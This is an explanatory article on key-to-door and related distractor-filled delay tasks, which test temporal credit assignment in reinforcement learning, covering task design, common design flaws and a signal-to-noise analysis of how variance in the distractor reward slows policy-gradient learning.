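# Key-to-door and other distractor-filled delay tasks as tests of temporal credit assignment

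## Reward, return and the problem of crediting an early action

Key-to-door is a game that researchers use to test whether a learning program can connect an early action with a reward that comes much later. In phase 1, the player is in a room with a key and can pick it up or leave it, scoring no points either way. In phase 2, the player is in another room with apples, each worth points. In phase 3, the player faces a locked door with a prize behind it. A player with the key gets the prize, and a player without it gets nothing more. Collecting apples does not depend on having the key and does not affect the door.

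The best strategy is to take the key every time. Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, built the game as a simulated first-person world, but the conventional learning programs in their main comparison did not reliably pick up the key. The prize behind the door is the *distal reward*, and the apple-picking between the key and the prize is the *distractor phase*. Tasks with this structure test what the field calls temporal credit assignment.

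### The terms

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. The program is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is the *environment*. At each time step $t$, the environment is in a *state* $s_t$, a complete description of the situation, and the agent receives an *observation* $o_t$, which may show only part of that state. In key-to-door, the observation is a picture of the room. The state also includes whether the agent holds the key, which the picture might not show.

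The agent then takes an action $a_t$ and receives a *reward* $r_t$, a number that can be positive, negative or zero. Its *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. An agent that sees only part of the state has to base its actions on its history of observations instead. An *episode* is one complete run, from step 0 to a last step $T$. The environment then resets, and only what the agent has learned carries over.

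The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the episode:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k}$$

Here $k$ counts the steps of delay, and $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each of those steps. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. At $\gamma = 1$, the return is the plain sum of rewards, which is what "return" means wherever no discount is given.

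The value of a state is the average return the policy earns from that state onward, $V(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s]$. The agent does not know this average and has to learn to predict it from experience. The learned prediction is the *value function*.

Many methods improve the policy with a *policy gradient*. If $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, in practice the weights of a neural network, the simplest version changes them after each episode by

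$$\Delta\theta = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, G_t$$

The gradient term gives the direction to move $\theta$ that makes the action just taken more probable, and the return $G_t$ sets how far to move. The number a method uses to scale the gradient term is the *credit* the action receives, and most of the methods tested on key-to-door differ in how they compute it.

When every episode in a game earns some reward, the rule with raw returns makes every action the agent tries more probable, and learning depends on some of these increases being larger than others. Subtracting a *baseline* from the return helps. The baseline is a number that does not depend on the action, usually the predicted value, so the credit becomes $G_t - V(s_t)$. The average update stays the same, because the probabilities of all actions sum to one and a term common to all of them cancels. With a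 good prediction, the updates vary less around that average.

This difference estimates the *advantage*, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the average return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. A positive advantage means the action does better than the policy's average behaviour in the same state.

### The temporal credit assignment problem

The policy gradient credits each action with all the reward that follows it. Omitting earlier rewards introduces no bias, because an action cannot affect the past. Including all later rewards gives the correct credit on average, but the credit can be badly wrong in any single episode. In key-to-door, the apples come after the key, so the credit for taking the key includes the reward from every apple collected.

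Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who asked in 1961 how to distribute the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. They restate it as the problem of estimating, from finite experience, how much an action influences an outcome. The word *temporal* distinguishes it from structural credit assignment, which concerns how much credit or blame each parameter in a network deserves.

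An action can be optimal without influencing the outcome. Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate this with a small decision tree in which the first action alone determines the outcome. Every later action is optimal because no alternative would have been better, but none of them affects the result. An agent could therefore act optimally throughout the tree without identifying which of its actions mattered.

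Pignatelli and colleagues note that most methods rely on recency, giving more credit to actions closer in time to the reward. This often works because causes tend to come shortly before their effects. But when the action responsible for the reward happened much earlier, these methods reinforce irrelevant actions taken shortly before the reward.

The problem remains open for language models. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, collects 56 credit assignment methods for these models, all published since January 2024, and describes long tasks in which one wrong call to an outside tool on the third turn receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the same problem, that a reward for the final outcome does not show which decisions deserve credit.

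### Memory and exploration

An agent may walk past the key because it has not learned to credit the key for the later reward, because it has forgotten something, or because it has never tried the key. These failures look much alike in the agent's behavior.

Memory is the ability to recall past information when making a later decision. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, distinguish it from credit assignment by measuring a length for each. The policy memory length is the number of recent observations on which the agent's choice of action depends. The credit assignment length is the number of steps that must pass before the best action has earned more, on average, than any alternative. The credit assignment length of a whole task is the largest such number that occurs under an optimal policy.

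The time an agent must remember something can be much longer or shorter than the delay between an action and its reward. In Passive Visual Match, another game from Hung and colleagues, the agent starts in front of a coloured square, spends 30 seconds collecting apples, and then has to pick out the square of the same colour among four. It must remember the colour throughout the apple phase, but it gets the reward just after walking to the right square. Hung and colleagues solved the game using an agent with memory and $\gamma = 0.96$, a discount that gives little weight to rewards more than about 25 steps away.

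In phase 3 of key-to-door, the right action is to walk to the door whatever happened earlier, so the policy doesn't need to remember anything. Predicting the reward, however, requires knowing whether the agent took the key, and several methods exploit this. Taking the key brings no benefit until the end of the episode.

Ni and colleagues also built a pair of mazes that differ by a single step. In the Passive T-Maze the agent sees at the start which of two goals is the right one, walks down a corridor and turns towards it. In the Active T-Maze the hint lies one step to the left of the start, and the agent has to fetch it before setting off. Their estimates for the four tasks, as fractions of the episode or in steps, are these:

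| Task | Policy memory length | Credit assignment length |
|---|---|---|
| Passive T-Maze | whole episode | 1 step |
| Passive Visual Match | whole episode | at most 18 steps |
| Active T-Maze | whole episode | whole episode |
| Key-to-door | short | whole episode |

Agents built on a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, solved the passive maze at lengths up to 1,500 steps. In the active maze they failed at 250, as did agents with an older recurrent network. Ni and colleagues conclude that credit assignment was the bottleneck, because the transformer agents reached the junction and had shown they could remember for far longer. However, the hint in the active maze is worthless until the agent has also learned to use it, so the agent has to learn two things together. Key-to-door avoids this complication, because the key opens the door whether or not the agent remembers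 picking it up. Both kinds of agent had low success rates there too at 250 steps. The networks were small and the training short by present standards, so the results are better evidence of the difference between memory and credit assignment than of the limits of either.

Exploration is the problem of making the right action happen at least once. Pignatelli and colleagues use key-to-door to distinguish it from credit assignment. The first time an agent takes the key and opens the door, it does so by luck. Exploration supplies these lucky episodes, and credit assignment is the process of learning from them. Pignatelli and colleagues leave open what share of a method's experience must be successes before it starts to learn, but suggest judging methods by that share, with lower being better.

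The deep sea problem, one of the diagnostic tests in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019), tests exploration almost in isolation. The agent descends a grid of $N$ rows and receives a reward of 1 only if it moves right at every row, with a small penalty for each move right. Random play succeeds with probability $2^{-N}$, which is 1 in 1,024 for 10 rows and about 1 in $10^{15}$ for 50. No rule for assigning credit helps an agent that has never received the reward. The same suite tests credit assignment with an "umbrella problem", where only the first decision matters and a long chain of irrelevant variables follows it. The agent can easily try either first choice, but it is hard to learn that this was the decision that mattered.

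Agents' scores on the suite vary with the ability being tested. A deep Q-network, a standard agent that learns action values and has no memory, did quite well on the credit assignment tests and extremely poorly on the memory and exploration tests. An agent with a recurrent network was the only one to beat chance on the memory tests, but it typically did worse than the others on the remaining tests.

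### A one-decision example

A simplified version of the key-to-door task removes the memory and exploration problems and leaves the problem of crediting an early action. Its numbers are made up for illustration.

- At step 0 the agent takes the key with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves it.
- Over the next 60 steps it collects a distractor total $D$, which follows a normal distribution with mean 10. The standard deviation is 3 in the easy case and 10 in the hard case.
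- When the 60 steps are over, it receives 5 if it has the key and 0 if not.

The agent tries both actions half the time, so exploration is no obstacle, and it makes no later decision for which it would have to remember anything. (A normal distribution allows negative totals, in about one hard-case episode in six. One has to imagine a few rotten apples that cost points.)

Without discounting, the return from step 0 is $D$ plus the reward at the door. An agent that takes the key earns $10 + 5 = 15$ on average, and one that leaves it earns 10. The policy does each half the time, so the value at step 0 is 12.5. The true advantages follow:

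$$A(\text{take}) = 15 - 12.5 = +2.5 \qquad A(\text{leave}) = 10 - 12.5 = -2.5$$

The key is worth 5, so the advantages of taking it and skipping it always differ by 5. Their sizes depend on how often the policy already takes the key. Here it does so half the time, so the advantages are +2.5 and −2.5. If it took the key 90% of the time, they would be +0.5 and −4.5.

The standard deviation of $D$ does not enter this calculation, so the true advantages are the same in the easy and the hard case. The mean of 10 appears on both sides of the subtraction and cancels. A perfect method would therefore credit none of the apples' rewards to the key decision. The apples come after the key, but picking it up does not change how many the agent collects on average. In a full version of the game, credit for the apples belongs to the actions that gathered them in phase 2.

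In one episode of the hard case, the agent leaves the key and collects an apple reward of $D = 22$. In another, it takes the key but collects only $D = 6$, for a return of 11. A policy gradient with a perfect baseline of 12.5 gives leaving the key a credit of $22 - 12.5 = +9.5$ and taking it a credit of $11 - 12.5 = -1.5$. Both credits have the wrong sign. The errors, +12 and −4, equal the apple reward's deviations from its mean of 10.

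Over infinitely many episodes, these errors cancel. Suppose a single number $\theta$ sets the probability of taking the key through a logistic curve. At probability 0.5, the gradient term is +0.5 for taking the key and −0.5 for leaving it. The average update with raw returns is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 15 - 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 10 = 1.25$. With the true advantages it is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 2.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 2.5$, which is also 1.25. An agent with unlimited experience could therefore use either raw returns or true advantages. A real agent has a limited number of episodes, over which the random variation in the apple reward does not average out exactly.

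## How a key-to-door task is built and what each part controls for

Hung and colleagues built key-to-door in DeepMind Lab, a first-person 3D simulator, and described it in a 2018 paper that *Nature Communications* published the following year. Fifteen times a second, the agent receives a 64-by-64-pixel colour picture and chooses one of six movements, such as walking forward or turning left. Each picture and the movement that follows it make up one time step.

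Phase 1 lasts 5 seconds, or 75 steps. The agent starts in a corner of a small map of two square rooms joined by a passage, and the key lies at a random spot. When the agent touches the key, the key vanishes and a black rectangle covers most of the top half of the picture for one second, but the agent gets no reward.

Phase 2 lasts 30 seconds, or 450 steps, in an open room of 11 by 11 squares. Each square except the agent's starting square holds an apple with probability 0.3, and each apple is worth 5 points. In phase 3 the agent stands in a short corridor with a locked door halfway along it. If the agent touched the key in phase 1, it can open the door by walking into it and earn 10 points by reaching the object on the other side. Otherwise the door stays shut and the agent earns nothing in this phase.

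An agent that collects every apple gets 36 on average, worth 180 points, so the prize behind the door is small by comparison. The prize is also small relative to the chance variation in the apple total, which has a variance of $120 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 \times 5^2 = 630$ and so a standard deviation of about 25 points, two and a half times the prize.

Phases 1 and 2 have fixed lengths so that fetching the key doesn't reduce the time for collecting apples. If the apple phase began as soon as the agent left the first room, every step spent fetching the key would leave one fewer for apples. With fixed lengths, the agent has the same 450 steps among the apples whatever it did before. The rooms are separate so that an agent that meets the locked door cannot go back for the key. The key's position is random, so no fixed sequence of movements will fetch it every time. Phase 3 is deliberately easy,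 since a conventional agent can learn to walk down a corridor from the reward at the end of it.

### Acquiring information and causing an event

Hung and colleagues divide their tasks into two types. In an *information acquisition task*, the agent finds something out in phase 1 and must remember it through the distractor phase to use it in phase 3. In a *causation task*, such as key-to-door, the agent changes something in the environment in phase 1, and that change persists through the distractor phase and determines what the agent can earn in phase 3.

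Passive Visual Match, the memory game from the previous section, is the control for the first type. Phase 1 lasts 5 seconds and takes place in a short corridor. The game draws the four colours from a set of 16. In phase 3, stepping on the pad in front of the matching square earns 10 points and stepping on any other pad earns 1, so an agent that guesses averages 3.25 points.

No action in phase 1 of this game should receive credit, because the agent sees the square whether it moves or not. An agent that fails therefore has a problem with memory or with recognising colours. Hung and colleagues ran the game with apple phases of 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 seconds, and their main memory agent learned it in about the same number of episodes at every length. If the same agent fails another task with a 30-second gap, forgetting is therefore an unlikely cause. The agent also learned to match small photographs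 instead of coloured squares.

Active Visual Match differs from the passive version only in phase 1. The map is now the two rooms from key-to-door, and the agent has to search for the coloured square, which is placed on a random part of the wall. The task therefore requires both memory and long-term credit assignment. An agent that passes the passive version but fails the active one probably never learned to look for the square.

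The comparison is imperfect because the agent has to learn to seek out the colour while also learning to use it, as in Ni and colleagues' Active T-Maze. The problem is milder here because an agent that happens to wander past the square in some episodes can learn to use the colour before it learns to seek it out.

An agent can learn key-to-door without a large memory. Hung and colleagues trained an agent with an ordinary recurrent network and no separate memory store on a version with little variation in the apple reward, and it learned to take the key. They also tested whether their own method, which looks up memories by similarity, relied on the key and the door both being black. It learned just as easily with a blue key.

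### What the apples add

The apple phase puts a delay between the key and the door, adds a large amount of reward, and makes that reward vary from one episode to the next. Any of these could stop an agent from learning. Hung and colleagues changed the apples to separate these three effects, and the table gives the resulting totals for an agent that collects every apple.

| Apple setting | Mean total | Variance of total |
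|---|---|---|
| Standard: random number, 5 points each | 180 | 630 |
| Zero reward: random number, 0 points each | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed number: always 36, 5 points each | 180 | 0 |
| Variable value: random number, $r$ points with probability $1/r$, otherwise 0 | 36 | $36(r - 0.3)$ |

When the apples give zero reward, the 30-second delay remains and the apples still vanish when the agent touches them, but no other reward comes between the early action and its reward. Agents with memory and a discount factor close to 1 solved Active Visual Match in this form, so their failure in the standard form must come from the apples' reward rather than the delay alone.

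Fixing the number of apples separates the size of the apple reward from its variation. The game scatters exactly 36 apples over the room, which keeps the average reward at 180 points. The variance is zero only if the agent collects every apple. An agent that is still learning to gather apples might collect 10 in one episode and 25 in the next, so its reward still varies. In Hung and colleagues' runs, the fixed apples slowed the learning of the key while the agent was still learning to collect them. A random number of apples impaired learning much more, because the reward kept varying after the agent had become good at collecting them.

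The variable-value setting holds the mean at 36 points and raises the variance through $r$. At $r = 1$ every apple pays one point and the variance is about 25. At $r = 10$ most apples pay nothing, a few pay 10, and the variance is about 349. The best behaviour in phase 2 is the same throughout, so any difference in how well the agent learns to take the key comes from the variance. (The mean is only a fifth of that in the standard game, so results from the two are not directly comparable.)

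Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, built test environments around similar difficulties: noise from outside the agent's control, effects that arrive late, and the interleaving of separate tasks. A standard key-to-door episode has all three. The number of apples is outside noise, opening the door is a late effect of picking up the key, and apple-picking is a separate task that comes between the two. This combination makes the test demanding, but it also makes it hard to tell why an agent failed, so an experimenter who wants to know needs the modified apples as well.

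### Losses, chains and several things to find out

In all the games so far, the right early action leads to a gain. A crude method could pass them by making whatever the agent did in phase 1 more likely whenever a gain follows. Two Negative Keys tests for this by removing the gain. Phase 1 offers a red key and a blue key, in corners that swap at random, and only the first key the agent touches counts. Either key opens the door in phase 3. If the agent collects the object behind the door, it loses 1 point with the red key or 10 with the blue key. If it doesn't collect the object, it loses 20.

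The best possible reward in phase 3 is thus −1. To prefer the red key, the agent has to learn that −1 is better than what it would otherwise get, and an advantage measures this difference. The agent also has to choose between two objects, so it can't solve the game just by learning to pick things up.

Key-to-Door-to-Match combines a causation task with an information task and has five phases. The agent can first pick up a key. It then collects apples for 15 seconds and reaches a door that has a coloured square behind it but no reward. After another 15 seconds of collecting apples, it has to choose the square's colour from four options, earning 10 points or 1 point as in the other matching games. An agent without the key never sees the square and has to guess.

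Two early actions need credit, and neither has a reward nearby. Taking the key matters only because it lets the agent open the door, which matters only because of the match at the end. A method that can carry credit across one gap might learn to open the door when it happens to have the key, but never learn to fetch the key. To pass the task, the agent must learn that seeing the square is valuable, and then learn to take the key because it leads to the square.

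In each episode of Latent Information Acquisition, the agent has to find out which of three new objects are good and which are bad. The objects have random shapes and colours. When the agent touches one in phase 1, it disappears and there is a quarter-second flash, green for good or red for bad. After the apple phase, the same objects return in new positions. Touching a good one now earns 20 points, and touching a bad one loses 10.

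An agent that remembers nothing should still touch all three objects in phase 3, because a random object is worth $0.5 \times 20 - 0.5 \times 10 = 5$ points on average. This strategy averages 15 points per episode. An agent that checked all three objects in phase 1 can collect only the good ones and average 30. A phase 3 score of around 15 is therefore no evidence that the agent has learned to check objects in phase 1.

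This game also requires exploration within the episode. In the key tasks, one pickup is enough, but here the agent has 5 seconds to search a room where the objects could be in any of several places, and each object it reaches increases the reward it can earn later. Hung and colleagues counted the objects that agents touched in phase 1, which measures the learned behaviour more directly than the score does.

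### Smaller versions

The DeepMind Lab games are slow to run, and an agent has to learn to interpret images before it can learn anything about keys. Later researchers rebuilt key-to-door as a *grid world*, a board of cells on which the agent moves one cell at a time.

In *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021) drew the agent, the key, the apples and the door as single coloured pixels. Phase 1 lasts 15 steps and phase 2 lasts 60. Each apple is worth 1 point. An agent with the key gets 5 points for opening the door, and the episode ends when the door opens or after 10 steps of phase 3. The one-decision example in the previous section uses the same 60 steps and 5 points.

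Raposo and colleagues also made two versions with losses. In one, opening the door gives no reward and the agent loses 1 point at every step of phase 3, so the key is useful because it ends the episode sooner. The other has a yellow key that leads to −1 at the door, a red key that leads to −2, and a penalty of 5 for leaving the door closed. This is close to Hung and colleagues' Two Negative Keys, but the keys differ by 1 point instead of 9. The smaller difference is harder to detect, at least if the apple reward varies as much in both tasks.

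EFAVDB, a data science blog, has a public version built with MiniGrid, an open collection of grid worlds, during OpenAI's 2020 Scholars programme. The agent sees only the seven-by-seven block of cells in front of it. It has 30 steps to find the key, 50 steps to open four gifts worth 3 points each, and 70 steps to reach a green goal cell. The goal pays 20 points with the key and 5 without it, minus up to 0.9 points for slowness.

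| | DeepMind Lab original | Single-pixel grid world | MiniGrid version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 75 steps | 15 steps | 30 steps |
| Phase 2 | 450 steps | 60 steps | 50 steps |
| Distractor reward | about 36 apples, 5 points each | scattered apples, 1 point each | 4 gifts, 3 points each |
| Phase 3 reward with the key | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Phase 3 reward without the key | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The 5 points for reaching the goal without the key make an agent's failures easier to interpret. In the original, a phase 3 score of zero could mean that the agent did not take the key, or that it took the key but never walked through the door. In the MiniGrid version, an agent that settles at about 5 points has learned to reach the goal but has not learned to fetch the key.

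The MiniGrid version also varies one feature of phase 2 at a time. The distractor phase can last 0, 50, 100 or 200 steps, and each gift can be worth 0, 1, 5 or 8 points. To test variance, the game keeps the mean gift value at 5 and draws each value uniformly from either 3 to 7 or 0 to 10. With the wider range, each gift has a variance of 8.33, and the total for all four gifts has a standard deviation of about 5.8 points, compared with the 15 points that the key adds at the goal. In Hung and colleagues' standard game, the apple total has a standard deviation of 25 points, compared with a prize of 10. Relative to the reward for the key, the original is more than six times as noisy, so a method that passes the MiniGrid version might still fail there.

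The MiniGrid version also withholds the reward for reaching the goal until the last step of phase 3, even if the agent arrived early. In the standard setting, the reward therefore comes at least 120 steps after the key. The delay also separates the walk to the goal from its reward, which makes phase 3 harder than in the other versions, where the agent is rewarded as soon as it reaches the prize.

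### Look-alikes without a rewarded distractor

Many tasks have a key and a door but do not test the same thing as key-to-door. In DoorKey, a standard MiniGrid task, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on the other side, and only the goal brings a reward. The agent may need a very long time to reach the goal for the first time, so the task is a good test of exploration. Once the agent succeeds, however, the return contains only the reward that follows from getting through the door. The agent also controls the delay, which shrinks as it learns a shorter route, whereas in key-to-door even an optimal agent has to wait for the apple phase to end.

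*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) uses an even simpler task. The agent has to walk to the leftmost cell of a one-dimensional corridor for the key, then to the rightmost cell for the door. A language model chooses the moves from a text description. The corridor is small enough that the experimenters could calculate the true advantage of every move in every cell and compare their estimates with it, which few larger tasks allow.

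The method has a language model read the rest of an episode and write feedback on a particular move. It estimates the advantage from how much this feedback changes the probabilities of the possible moves. With about 10 episodes, the estimates were as accurate as those from averaging the returns of about 1,000. However, the corridor has no distractor phase, so the result doesn't show whether a large, irrelevant reward between the key and the door would affect the feedback.

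Language models pose a further difficulty because they have already learned from their training text that keys open doors, so they could credit the key without learning anything from the reward. The method is explicitly intended to use such knowledge, which is sensible. But testing whether a method can discover which early action mattered would require an early action whose importance the model could not infer from its name.

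Raposo and colleagues used two tasks without a distractor as steps towards key-to-door. In the Chain task, the agent starts in the middle of a row of 17 states and makes 10 moves. It then receives 1 point if it visited a particular *trigger state*, seven steps to the right of the start. The experimenters set the discount factor to zero at the final transition, which stops value from passing back across it and imitates an infinite delay. An agent that learns only by passing value back one step at a time cannot solve this task. However, the task has nothing to confuse a method that can assign credit directly across the gap.

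The second task is a delayed form of Catch, in which the agent moves a paddle to catch falling balls. It gets no reward until the end of the episode, when it receives 1 point for every ball it caught, out of 20 in the standard example. The final score is a somewhat noisy signal for any one attempt because it also reflects the other 19. This noise comes from the agent's own mistakes and disappears as the agent improves, whereas the reward from random apples keeps varying however well the agent plays. Raposo and colleagues treat long delays as only part of the problem and consider unrelated rewards during the delay the real challenge.

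### Faults that spoil the test

Even a correctly laid out task can give a misleading result if information about the key leaks into phase 2. If the agent can see the key in its hand while it collects apples, every observation in phase 2 shows whether the door will open. A value function could then predict the prize at each step from the current observation alone, and the task would no longer test whether a method can connect two events with nothing relevant between them. A visible key also affects methods that assign credit in hindsight from later observations.

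The MiniGrid version avoids this problem by taking the key from the agent for phase 2 and returning it for phase 3. The agent can then see at the goal whether it has the key, so it needs no memory to predict its reward there. EFAVDB states that the task does not test whether an agent can store memories. The task is therefore a weak test of methods that depend on recalling the key at the door, though it suits methods that assign credit without using the agent's memory.

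Hung and colleagues' original task has a small leak of this kind. The black rectangle that marks the pickup stays on the screen for one second, even if phase 2 begins. An agent that touches the key at the last moment sees the rectangle for up to 15 of the 450 apple steps. Its view of the apples is poorer during those steps, so the key can slightly affect what it collects. Hung and colleagues' analysis treats phases 1 and 2 as only approximately independent, because the agent's internal state also carries over. The leak is probably too brief to change their results, but removing the rectangle when phase 1 ends would easily fix it.

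How often an untrained agent takes the key by chance also matters. In the one-decision example, if the agent takes the key with probability $p$, the average update is $5p(1-p)$, which is 1.25 at $p = 0.5$, 0.45 at $p = 0.9$ and about 0.05 at $p = 0.01$. When the key lies in the agent's path, the agent takes it in almost every episode and often opens the door without having learned why, so better credit assignment can improve little. When the key is very hard to find, most failures are failures of exploration. In Hung and colleagues' game, the untrained agent took the key in a small fraction of episodes, which gave it some examples to learn from.

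The Chain task is nearer the difficult end. Raposo and colleagues put the chance that a random agent visits the trigger state at 0.8%, which is the probability of walking straight there in seven moves. But the agent has 10 moves, so it can also take one step back and recover, which raises the chance to about 2%.

Chance can also make a failing agent look partly successful. In Active Visual Match, one of Hung and colleagues' agents scored about 4.5 in phase 3, above the 3.25 expected from guessing, although it had not learned to look for the square. If it always stepped on a pad, it chose correctly in about 39% of episodes. An agent would score about the same if it saw the square by chance in roughly one episode in five, remembered it, and guessed in the rest. An agent that moves at random in phase 1 and plays phase 3 properly is therefore a better baseline than one that only guesses. Counting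 how often the agent takes the key or finds the square is better still.

Finally, agents may differ in how well they collect apples. An agent that ignores the apples gets almost no distractor reward, so its task is much like the zero-reward version. It could learn to take the key sooner than an agent that collects more apples, and so appear to have the better method of credit assignment. Hung and colleagues therefore checked that their agents did about equally well in phase 2, and Raposo and colleagues report that both of their agents learned to collect all the apples.

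The total score is a poor measure of credit assignment. In the original game, an agent that misses two of the 36 apples loses 10 points, as much as the prize behind the door is worth, so a small improvement in apple-picking could hide a failure to take the key. Hung and colleagues judge agents mainly by the reward in phase 3. EFAVDB does the same, and uses the overall return to check that the agent also opens its gifts.

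## Why unrelated rewards hide the effect of the key

The apples do not change how much the key is worth, but they make its worth hard to detect in any one episode. Hung and colleagues measure this difficulty with a *signal-to-noise ratio*, which is the squared length of the expected gradient divided by the variance of the gradient estimate. If the policy has many parameters, this variance is the sum of the variances of their updates. Nearly every episode moves the policy in the right direction when the ratio is far above 1, but most of each update is noise when the ratio is far below 1.

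### Deriving the ratio

Hung and colleagues derive the ratio in their supplement. They consider only the part of the policy gradient that comes from phase 1 actions, and they set $\gamma = 1$. They assume that events in phase 2 are independent of the agent's actions in phase 1, and that a baseline has already removed the mean from the returns. They also ignore any effect of the apple phase on the agent's memory, and therefore on its behaviour at the door.

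Phase 1 gives no reward, so every action in it has the same return. This return is the apple total $D$ plus the phase 3 reward, here called $F$. Write $\tilde D$ and $\tilde F$ for these two quantities with their means subtracted, and $g$ for the sum of the gradient terms in phase 1:

$$g = \sum_{t \in \text{phase 1}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) \qquad \Delta\theta = g\,(\tilde D + \tilde F)$$

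The signal is the average of this update, $\mathbb{E}[g\tilde D] + \mathbb{E}[g\tilde F]$. Because $D$ is independent of the phase 1 actions, the first term equals $\mathbb{E}[g]\,\mathbb{E}[\tilde D]$, which is zero. The expected gradient is therefore $\mathbb{E}[g\tilde F]$, the same as in a game with no apple phase.

The noise comes from how far a single update strays from that average:

$$\Delta\theta - \mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta] = g\tilde D + \left(g\tilde F - \mathbb{E}[g\tilde F]\right)$$

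Squaring the length of this expression and averaging gives one term for the apples, one for the door, and a cross term. The cross term is zero, because $\tilde D$ averages zero and is independent of everything it multiplies. The apple term is $\mathbb{E}[\|g\|^2 \tilde D^2]$, and independence splits it into $\mathrm{Var}(D)$ times $\mathbb{E}\|g\|^2$. With $C$ for $\mathbb{E}\|g\|^2$ and $N_0$ for the variance of the update in a game without phase 2, the result is

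$$\text{SNR} \approx \frac{\|\mathbb{E}[g\tilde F]\|^2}{\mathrm{Var}(D)\,C + N_0}$$

$C$ depends on the policy but not on any reward, so the apple reward affects the ratio only through its variance in the denominator. When that variance is large, doubling it halves the ratio. A better baseline that uses only what the agent has seen in phase 1 cannot help, because nothing in the first room shows how many apples will be in the second.

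### The ratio for a single decision

In the one-decision example, the agent takes the key with probability $p$, a logistic function of a single parameter. The gradient term is $1-p$ when the agent takes the key and $-p$ when it does not, so $C = p(1-p)$.

At $p = 0.5$ the expected gradient is 1.25. Without apples, every episode would produce exactly this update ($0.5 \times 2.5$ with the key, $-0.5 \times -2.5$ without it), so $N_0 = 0$. With apples, the ratio is

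$$\text{SNR} = \frac{1.25^2}{0.25 \times \mathrm{Var}(D)} = \frac{6.25}{\mathrm{Var}(D)}$$

In the easy case, where $D$ has a standard deviation of 3, the ratio is $6.25/9 = 0.69$. In the hard case, where the standard deviation is 10, the ratio is $6.25/100 = 0.0625$. A single update in the hard case has a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 5, so it moves the policy away from the key in about 40% of episodes, compared with about 20% in the easy case.

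Averaging the updates from $n$ independent episodes divides the variance by $n$ and so multiplies the ratio by $n$. The hard case needs 16 episodes to reach a ratio of 1, and even then the averaged update has the wrong sign about 16% of the time. With 64 episodes, the ratio is 4 and the sign is wrong about 2% of the time.

An untrained agent will probably take the key less than half the time. If it does so with probability $p = 0.1$, the expected gradient is $5 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.45$, and its square is 0.2025. The apples contribute $0.09 \times 100 = 9$ to the variance in the hard case. The door now contributes 1.44 as well, because a rare pickup produces a large update and the more common failure produces a tiny one. The ratio of the squared expected gradient to the variance is $0.2025/10.44 \approx 0.019$, so the agent needs about 52 episodes to reach a ratio of 1.

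For a prize of size $b$, the same calculation gives

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{b^2\,p(1-p)}{\mathrm{Var}(D) + b^2(1-2p)^2}$$

At $p = 0.01$, the hard case needs about 500 episodes, which include five pickups on average, as do the 52 episodes at $p = 0.1$. When the agent seldom takes the key, it has to play through many uninformative episodes to collect enough successful examples. The formula gives the same ratio at $p = 0.9$ as at $p = 0.1$, so the updates become noisy again as the agent nears the right policy.

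Hung and colleagues cite Roberts and Tedrake's *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Analysis of Policy Gradient Algorithms* for the claim that a low ratio harms learning. Roberts and Tedrake define the ratio differently, as the average squared size of the update along the true gradient divided by its average squared size perpendicular to the gradient. (With one parameter there is no perpendicular direction, so their ratio would be infinite in the one-decision example however much the apples varied.) They study weight perturbation, a method that nudges all the parameters at random and then moves them according to the change in cost. For $N$ parameters and no outside noise, their ratio is $3/(N-1)$. Very strong noise lowers it to $1/(N-1)$, the value for a random walk. In tests with 2 to 10 parameters, learning slowed as the ratio fell. These results support the claim that a lower ratio harms learning, but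 they do not indicate how low a ratio a large network can tolerate, because the problems were tiny and the ratio was defined differently.

### How much the apple reward varies

For an agent that collects every apple, the total apple reward has a variance of 630 in the standard room and $36(r - 0.3)$ in the variable-value version. Both rooms have 120 squares, each holding an apple with probability 0.3. In the variable-value version, an apple pays $r$ points with probability $1/r$ and otherwise nothing, so a square yields $r$ points with probability $0.3/r$. The reward from each square has a mean of 0.3 and a mean square of $0.3r$, so its variance is $0.3r - 0.09$. Multiplying by 120 gives $36(r - 0.3)$.

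Hung and colleagues used $r$ = 1, 3, 6 and 10 and reported variances of 25, 100, 196 and 361. These differ slightly from the formula's values because they are the squares of standard deviations rounded to 5, 10, 14 and 19. The last two columns of the table treat phase 1 as a single decision with a key probability of 0.1 and a prize of 10.

| Apple setting | Variance by formula | Variance as reported | Ratio for one episode | Episodes for a ratio of 1 |
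|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r = 1$ | 25.2 | 25 | 0.101 | 10 |
| $r = 3$ | 97.2 | 100 | 0.056 | 18 |
| $r = 6$ | 205.2 | 196 | 0.033 | 30 |
| $r = 10$ | 349.2 | 361 | 0.022 | 46 |
| Standard room | 630 | 630 | 0.013 | 77 |

The ratios in the real game are probably lower. The agent needs a series of movements to fetch the key, and all 75 of its choices in phase 1 receive the same noisy credit, even though many of them don't affect whether it gets the key.

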